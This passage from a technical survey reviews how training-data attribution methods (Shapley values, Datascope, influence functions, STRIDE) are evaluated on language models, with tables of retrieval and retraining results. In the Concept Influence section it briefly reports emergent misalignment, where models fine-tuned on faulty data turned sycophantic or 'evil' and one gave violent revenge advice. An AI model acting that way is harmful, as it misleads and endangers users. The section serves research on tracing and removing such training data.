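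A text's source is also a poor guide to its effect on training. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) identified with 98.7% accuracy which model had written passages about financial risk. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a change of style. Armstrong then ran three rounds of generating text and retraining on part of it, choosing the texts either by source or by a score from a separate model. The two rules chose different texts, but Armstrong found no stable difference in how much the models deteriorated. Armstrong reran the whole pipeline to compare these rules, but did not check the predicted effect of removing an example.

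*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) comes closer to such a check. It studies tabular-data models trained on artificial tasks, and distinguishes each task's known origin, its attribution score, and the effect of removing tasks and retraining. But the collection of tasks is fixed, so the test starts after the tasks are generated.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) skips a whole stage and starts the next one from the checkpoint before the skipped stage, with the same data and settings. This measures what the skipped stage contributed through the parameters, but misses any effect it had by producing the next stage's data.

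### Shapley values without derivatives

Jumps are no obstacle to a method that compares actual results with and without an example. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages this comparison over all subsets of the data. If $u(S)$ is the quality of the result with only the examples in $S$, the value of example $i$ among $n$ is

$$v_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big].$$

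For the filter with three ratings, let $u$ be 1 if it keeps the document and 0 if not, and suppose it drops documents without ratings.

| Rating | Derivative | Effect of removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −1 | 5/6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |

The rating of 0.6 gets a positive Shapley value because it would be enough on its own to keep the document. The rating of 0.3 gets a negative value because adding it to the 0.6 alone would cause the filter to drop the document. The values sum to 1, which is the difference in outcome between having all the ratings and having none. A Shapley value therefore does not predict the effect of removing an example from the full dataset.

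A set of 40 examples already has about a trillion subsets. Monte Carlo methods sample some of them and rerun the pipeline on each. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2024) presents Datascope, which avoids most of this work for pipelines that prepare data and then train a classifier.

Datascope first records which source rows each prepared row depends on. In a map pipeline, each source row produces at most one prepared row. In a fork pipeline, it can produce several, such as rotated copies of an image. In a join, a prepared row combines rows from different tables and disappears if any of those rows is missing. Datascope can use these records to determine which prepared rows would remain for any subset of the source rows without rerunning the preparation.

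Datascope then replaces the trained model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example by a vote among the $K$ most similar training examples. Only those $K$ examples affect a prediction, so it can count the subsets that lead to each vote instead of listing them. For $N$ source rows, the computation grows as $N^2$ in a map pipeline and at most as $N^4$ in a join.

To test this, Karlaš and colleagues gave half the training examples wrong labels (unless a dataset already contained human errors), corrected the labels in the order of each method's ranking, and measured the real model's accuracy as they went. They repeated each experiment ten times. Datascope was usually about as good as Monte Carlo sampling at finding which labels to correct, and much faster. On census data with a model built from decision trees, it took 1.5 seconds, compared with 611 seconds for 100 rounds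 of sampling. An earlier version, *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022), reports speed-ups of up to 10,000 times.

This tests a complete pipeline with retraining, but it measures how well the values guide repairs, not whether they equal the real model's Shapley values. The pipelines are also simpler than those of language models, since each trains one classifier at the end and keeps any earlier neural network fixed.

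Many preparation steps use a summary of the whole dataset, such as the mean for rescaling a column. Every prepared row then depends on every source row, which would make the calculation intractable. Datascope computes the summary once from all the data and reuses it for every subset. This is reasonable for a mean over many rows, which hardly changes when one is removed. For a filter trained on people's ratings, the same shortcut would keep the filter's decisions the same for every subset, so the rating of 0.9 would get no credit for leading the filter to keep the document.

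## Tests on language models

Retraining a large language model takes so much computation that researchers have often judged influence scores by reading the highest-scoring texts. This tests relevance, meaning whether the texts state the fact, use the grammar or show the behaviour in question. In a counterfactual test, researchers instead remove texts, retrain the model and measure how its output changes. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

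### Reading the highest-scoring texts

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues began work on this scale by using EK-FAC to compute influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. To score the training texts for a whole batch of queries (the outputs to be explained) in one pass over the data, they had to compress each query's gradient, as *Under the Influence* explains.

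Grosse and colleagues then read the top-ranked texts. They concluded that the scores depended more on surface features than on meaning, although in larger models the top texts shared fewer words with the query and related to it more abstractly. They did not retrain the 52-billion-parameter model with any of these texts removed, so the trend with size could come from how larger models learn or from how the approximations behave in them.

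Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). If the conclusion in the title is right, the most influential text for a reasoning question, such as an arithmetic problem, may show how to solve such problems without containing the answer. For factual questions, *Under the Influence* reports that texts supporting the fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases, although one would expect the answer itself to appear there.

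In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which compresses the gradients and estimates curvature from their average products. It gives less weight to directions that are prominent in all the queries and scales every gradient to length one, so that a few texts with huge gradients do not dominate. Still, BM25 was better at finding texts that state a given fact. BM25 is a standard search formula that does not use the model and ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

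This result may mean that influence functions are poor at finding where a model learned a fact. It may instead mean that BM25 measures something different, because a model can learn a fact partly from texts that never state it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which texts the model learned from.

### Deleting a property from the training data

In *Under the Influence*, the researchers choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and delete every training sentence that a filter identifies as having it. They train a full model on all the data and a filtered model on what remains. If only the full model handles a test case correctly, they infer that it learned the property from the deleted sentences, and check whether influence scores for that case pick out those sentences.

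They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The models had 125 million parameters up to 1.3 billion tokens and 356 million beyond that. The four grammatical properties were:

- "there" with a quantifier ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars");
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore");
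- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?");
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself").

A model passes a test case if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the full model, then of the filtered model.

| Property | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
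|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifier | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| "Anymore" and similar | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| Question word order | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |
| Reflexives | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |

With more data, filtering clearly removed much of what the models had learned, except for "there" with a quantifier. That property is easy to learn, and the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

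The smallest models are a less convincing case. With 68 million tokens, filtering slightly improved accuracy on reflexives. The full model was right on 276 test pairs that the filtered model got wrong, but the reverse was true of 312 pairs, so there is little reason to think the full model learned the 276 from the deleted sentences. Each comparison also uses a single pair of runs with the same initial parameters but different data orders, so some of the differences must be noise.

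### Which sentences the scores pick out

The study compares three influence methods: TrackStar, K-FAC (without EK-FAC's correction) and gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. If $g_s$ is the gradient for a test sentence, $g_z$ the gradient for a training sentence and $\hat H$ the method's curvature matrix, the score is

$$I(z,s)=\cos\big(\hat H^{-1/2}g_s,\;\hat H^{-1/2}g_z\big).$$

A positive score means that the training sentence supports the test sentence. Because a cosine ignores the lengths of the two vectors, these scores can rank training sentences but cannot predict how much removing one would change the loss.

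To focus on the property itself, the researchers subtract the score for the wrong sentence from the score for the correct one:

$$\Delta(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

They computed this for a sample of five million training sentences and recorded how many of the ten highest-ranked ones had the property. These are the percentages for the largest model, averaged over the test cases that only the full model got right:

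| Property | Test cases | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifier | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Anymore" and similar | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on every property, so approximating the curvature seems worthwhile, but on question word order TrackStar did much worse than using no curvature. Precision on reflexives was higher in the models trained on less data, but the evidence that these models learned from the deleted sentences is also the weakest. The amount of training data made only a modest difference for the other properties.

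BM25 was about as good as K-FAC on question word order and worse than the best influence method on "there" and "anymore". It scored 100% on reflexives, but this was an easy test for BM25 because the filter defined the property by the reflexive words, and BM25 can search for those words directly when a sentence pair differs only in "himself" and "herself".

The influence methods also relied heavily on particular words. When K-FAC found a sentence with the right property in the largest model, that sentence contained the same key word as the test sentence 96% of the time for reflexives and 79% of the time for "anymore" and similar words. Ranking by the correct sentence alone, without subtracting the wrong one, worked almost as well for "there" and question word order, but much worse for the other two properties. In ordinary use, someone investigating a model's output may not have a suitable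 wrong sentence to subtract.

If the scores depend on what the model learned, they should identify the property more often in test cases that only the full model got right than in the others. They generally did, but the difference was small for reflexives and question word order, so the scores for these two properties may partly reflect similar wording, whether or not the model learned from it.

A comparison of ways to apply K-FAC suggests another weakness of retrieval tests, which is that methods can perform almost equally well on them while ranking individual sentences quite differently. Using 16 test cases per property, the researchers compared the batched calculation introduced by Grosse and colleagues with two faster ones based on random projections. Among the sentences with the property, the batched scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, yet the batched version's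 precision was never more than six percentage points below the best.

### Facts

To test factual knowledge, the researchers used 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model had to pick the right answer from 5 to 60 candidates under three phrasings. Because their main corpus supported few of these facts, they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia text, the two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences for 3,221 facts, compared with 601 in the largest sample of the main corpus.

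For each fact that the full Wikipedia model had learned, the researchers deleted every sentence mentioning both of its entities. If an entity occurred in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they deleted all of its mentions. The effect was surprisingly small. The full model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts, and the filtered model still got 398 of those right. It may have inferred them from related facts or chosen answers that are common in general. The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed, perhaps sometimes because the deletions had removed a plausible wrong answer.

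This leaves 261 facts that only the full Wikipedia model got right and 52 in the main corpus. At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities for the Wikipedia facts, and at most 35% for the main-corpus facts. TrackStar did best, followed closely by K-FAC, and gradient similarity did worst.

The best influence method beat BM25 on facts, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, but the subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage. If the correct sentence places Paris in France and the wrong one places it in Germany, the shared words cancel and BM25 simply searches for "France". BM25 did substantially better without the subtraction.

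Of the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked highest, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name a large share of a very short text's score. Other sentences used the right phrase, such as "capital of", but about a different place.

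In these results, a sentence with only one entity counts as a miss, even if the researchers had deleted it for the retraining test. More importantly, the researchers chose which sentences to delete by their content and never retrained a model without the highest-scoring sentences. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the misses are errors or sentences that helped the model learn the fact in a less obvious way.

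### Deleting what the scores select

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that help a language model learn a grammatical construction they do not contain. They studied 15 constructions, using five models of 67 million parameters each, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The data order was the same for all five models, but their initial parameters differed.

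Accuracy would be a useless measurement here because its derivative is zero or undefined. Dai and colleagues used a smooth substitute. For a correct sentence $x^+$ and a wrong sentence $x^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\log p_\theta(x^+)-\log p_\theta(x^-),$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. Each pair's gradient has the weight $\sigma(-m)$, so a pair the model cannot decide on counts with weight 0.5, while one with a comfortable margin of 4 counts with only 0.018.

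They ranked the training sentences with EK-FAC, left out those that contained the construction according to a filter, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They deleted these sentences and retrained each model from its original initial parameters. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest among those without the construction. Five constructions were common enough for them to delete 60,000 direct examples as well. The average accuracies for these five, on test pairs that had played no part in the ranking, were:

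| Construction | No deletion | Random | Influential, not direct | BM25, not direct | Direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Passive | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| "More than" and "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 74.3 | 71.3 |

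Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones for all 15 constructions in all five models. The additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the influential sentences for one construction had little effect on most of the others, so these sentences were not simply useful for every construction.

The influential sentences mattered more than the direct examples, but this comparison is somewhat uneven. The influential sentences came from the top of a ranking, while Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and left between 13% and 87% of them in the training data.

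In one test pair, patients "who can sell some couch" failed to investigate either "themselves" or "itself". An influential sentence for this construction was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive that agrees with its subject but lacks the relative clause that the filter requires. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test pairs than random sentences did. But for the 11 constructions that allow the comparison, they met the filter's structural conditions more often than random sentences did, typically 4.7 times as often.

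This is good evidence that influence scores can find training data that matter. But it concerns a large group of sentences, and Dai and colleagues did not check whether the scores predict the size of the effect. In some cases, deletion also seems to have changed the models' preferences oddly. For one reflexive construction, accuracy fell from 55% to 6%. A model that had only lost the rule should score about 50%, but this one almost always preferred the wrong sentence. The test pairs come from a few templates with a limited vocabulary, so deleting the sentences may have affected a preference for certain phrasings as well as knowledge of grammar.

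The test required 270 retrained models, which is feasible only because the models and their training data were small.

### What a failed retrieval means

These experiments help interpret a poor retrieval score. *Under the Influence* gives "the boy hurt his knee" as an example of a sentence that might support "the boy hurt himself", although it counts as a miss. In the retraining tests of Dai and colleagues, sentences like this, with only part of a construction, had a large effect. So a method that ranks them highly may measure influence correctly and still score poorly on retrieval.

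Conversely, deleting the sentences that BM25 selected usually made little difference, although they shared the most words with the test pairs. The deletions would probably have had a larger effect if direct examples had not been excluded from BM25's selection, but the result still shows that shared vocabulary is a poor guide to influence.

However, if indirect influence could explain every irrelevant-looking result, no retrieval test could ever count against a method. The claim that such a text was influential is a prediction that retraining without it would change the model's answers, and that prediction needs testing. For the facts in the Wikipedia experiment, one could delete the top-ranked sentences that mention only one entity, retrain the model, and compare how much worse its answers get than when random mentions of the same entity are deleted. If there were no difference, the scores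 would have failed both the retrieval and retraining tests, and there would be no reason to treat them as an explanation of the model's answers.

Some kinds of miss are more plausible as real influences than others. Mentions of a single entity could well help a model learn which answers are plausible, while place names followed by a date look more like a side effect of the scaling. The fact-retrieval experiment of Bao and colleagues did not involve retraining either, so it leaves the same question open.

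MAGIC's exact derivatives predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly when researchers removed small random subsets of fine-tuning data, so the difficulty is not with the idea of influence itself. The methods feasible for pretraining data are far more approximate, and researchers cannot use the apparent relevance of the listed texts to judge how much accuracy has been lost.

### Disagreement between methods

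If several methods gave similar rankings, one might trust them more even without retraining. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds: those that use gradients, the model's internal activations or attention patterns, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models with up to eight billion parameters on five datasets and compared the methods' rankings of 1,000 documents in each case.

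Methods of different kinds agreed little, almost regardless of the base model. Methods of the same kind often had similar representations of documents, but their rankings agreed less well. Only the two embedding methods had both similar representations and clearly similar rankings.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Among methods of different kinds, only word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 65%. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods may agree about pairs of documents even if their full rankings correlate weakly, which would explain why quite different methods often do equally well in practical tasks.

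There is a problem with this explanation. The usual measure of agreement about pairs is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each test example, and the weight can be negative. Its accuracy is therefore roughly

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

which is just as high for a completely reversed ranking as for an identical one. Plain gradient similarity and the curvature-adjusted version had high prediction accuracy but almost no correlation on average. This suggests that their rankings agreed for some test examples and were reversed for others. For someone who wants to know whether a document raised or lowered the loss, a reversed ranking is not a useful form of agreement.

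The comparison shows that the choice of method largely determines which texts get the credit. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could exploit this by picking whichever method supports the claim they want to make. The comparison does not show which methods are right, because it has no retrained models to check them against.

### Measuring a concept instead of a loss

Part of the trouble with relevance may come from the measurement. The loss on one particular answer depends on every word in it, including words that have nothing to do with the behaviour under investigation. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with the strength of a concept inside the model. They take a direction $v$ among the activations of one layer that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil", and measure how far the activations $a(x;\theta)$ for a prompt $x$ point that way:

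$$\phi(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta).$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the activations in the parameters, the gradient of the measurement is $J^\top v$, and the influence of a training example $z$ is

$$-v^\top J\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta).$$

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by topic. The examples found with the ordinary influence function covered topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while those found with the new measurement covered slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

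Kowal and colleagues also tested the attribution scores by fine-tuning again. Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly faulty data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, can make it harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters on four datasets, each half faulty and half normal, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were. Removing the examples with the highest attribution scores and repeating the fine-tuning substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only those examples made it stronger. On the insecure code, the "evil" rating was near 1 out of 100 with all the data and about ten times as high with only the selected examples.

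The concept measurement worked better than the loss throughout these experiments, but a much simpler method often did well too. It computes how far each training text's activations point in the direction $v$, with no gradient, Hessian or estimate of what training would change. This method took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while each influence method took about 1,160 seconds.

On a collection of real conversations between people and assistants, the simple method gave the best results. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the simple method rated safest gave the same instruction score, but an "evil" rating of only 0.8.

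Removing harmful text makes a model less harmful, but such text can be recognized without estimating influence, so successful filtering is weak evidence that influence scores are accurate. The dataset of faulty solutions to maths problems is a more demanding test because a wrong calculation does not look harmful. The simple method sometimes failed completely on this dataset, and the influence methods were more reliable. They appear to have detected an effect of training that was not visible in the text.

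### Estimating influence from subsets

*STRIDE* avoids parameter gradients altogether. It starts from the effects of removing whole subsets of the data and works back to the individual examples. Let $y_k$ be the effect of removing subset $k$ on a measurement, and let $M_{ki}$ be 1 if the subset contains example $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the effects add up, then

$$y = Mw,$$

where $w$ contains the influence of each example. With 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million examples, this equation has infinitely many solutions. The method chooses one in which most influences are zero, by minimizing

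$$\tfrac12\|y-Mw\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|.$$

For example, if only one of seven texts matters, testing three subsets can identify it. Each text belongs to a different combination of the subsets, so the subsets that show an effect match only one text.

Retraining a language model 1,000 times would take far too much computation, so *STRIDE* simulates the effects of training on different subsets. For each subset, it learns a small correction to a fixed model's predictions. The correction has to improve the predictions for texts in the subset and leave those for other texts almost unchanged. An additional penalty pushes the corrections towards additive effects, so their additivity is not evidence that the effects of real training are additive.

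In pretraining experiments on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the method was reportedly more than 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives. It also had the highest linear datamodeling score of the methods compared, and this score, unlike retrieval, is a counterfactual test.

The method's main assumption is that few examples matter for any one output. Ignoring constant factors, the theory requires roughly 600 subsets to find 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, and about 5,000 subsets to find 500, which is more than the method uses. The assumption may be reasonable for an obscure fact, but grammar seems to depend on many more texts. For two constructions, Dai and colleagues also deleted only the 20,000 most influential sentences, which did about 60% as much damage as deleting 60,000. Their measurement averages over hundreds of test pairs, so a single test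 sentence might depend on fewer examples, but probably not on only 50.
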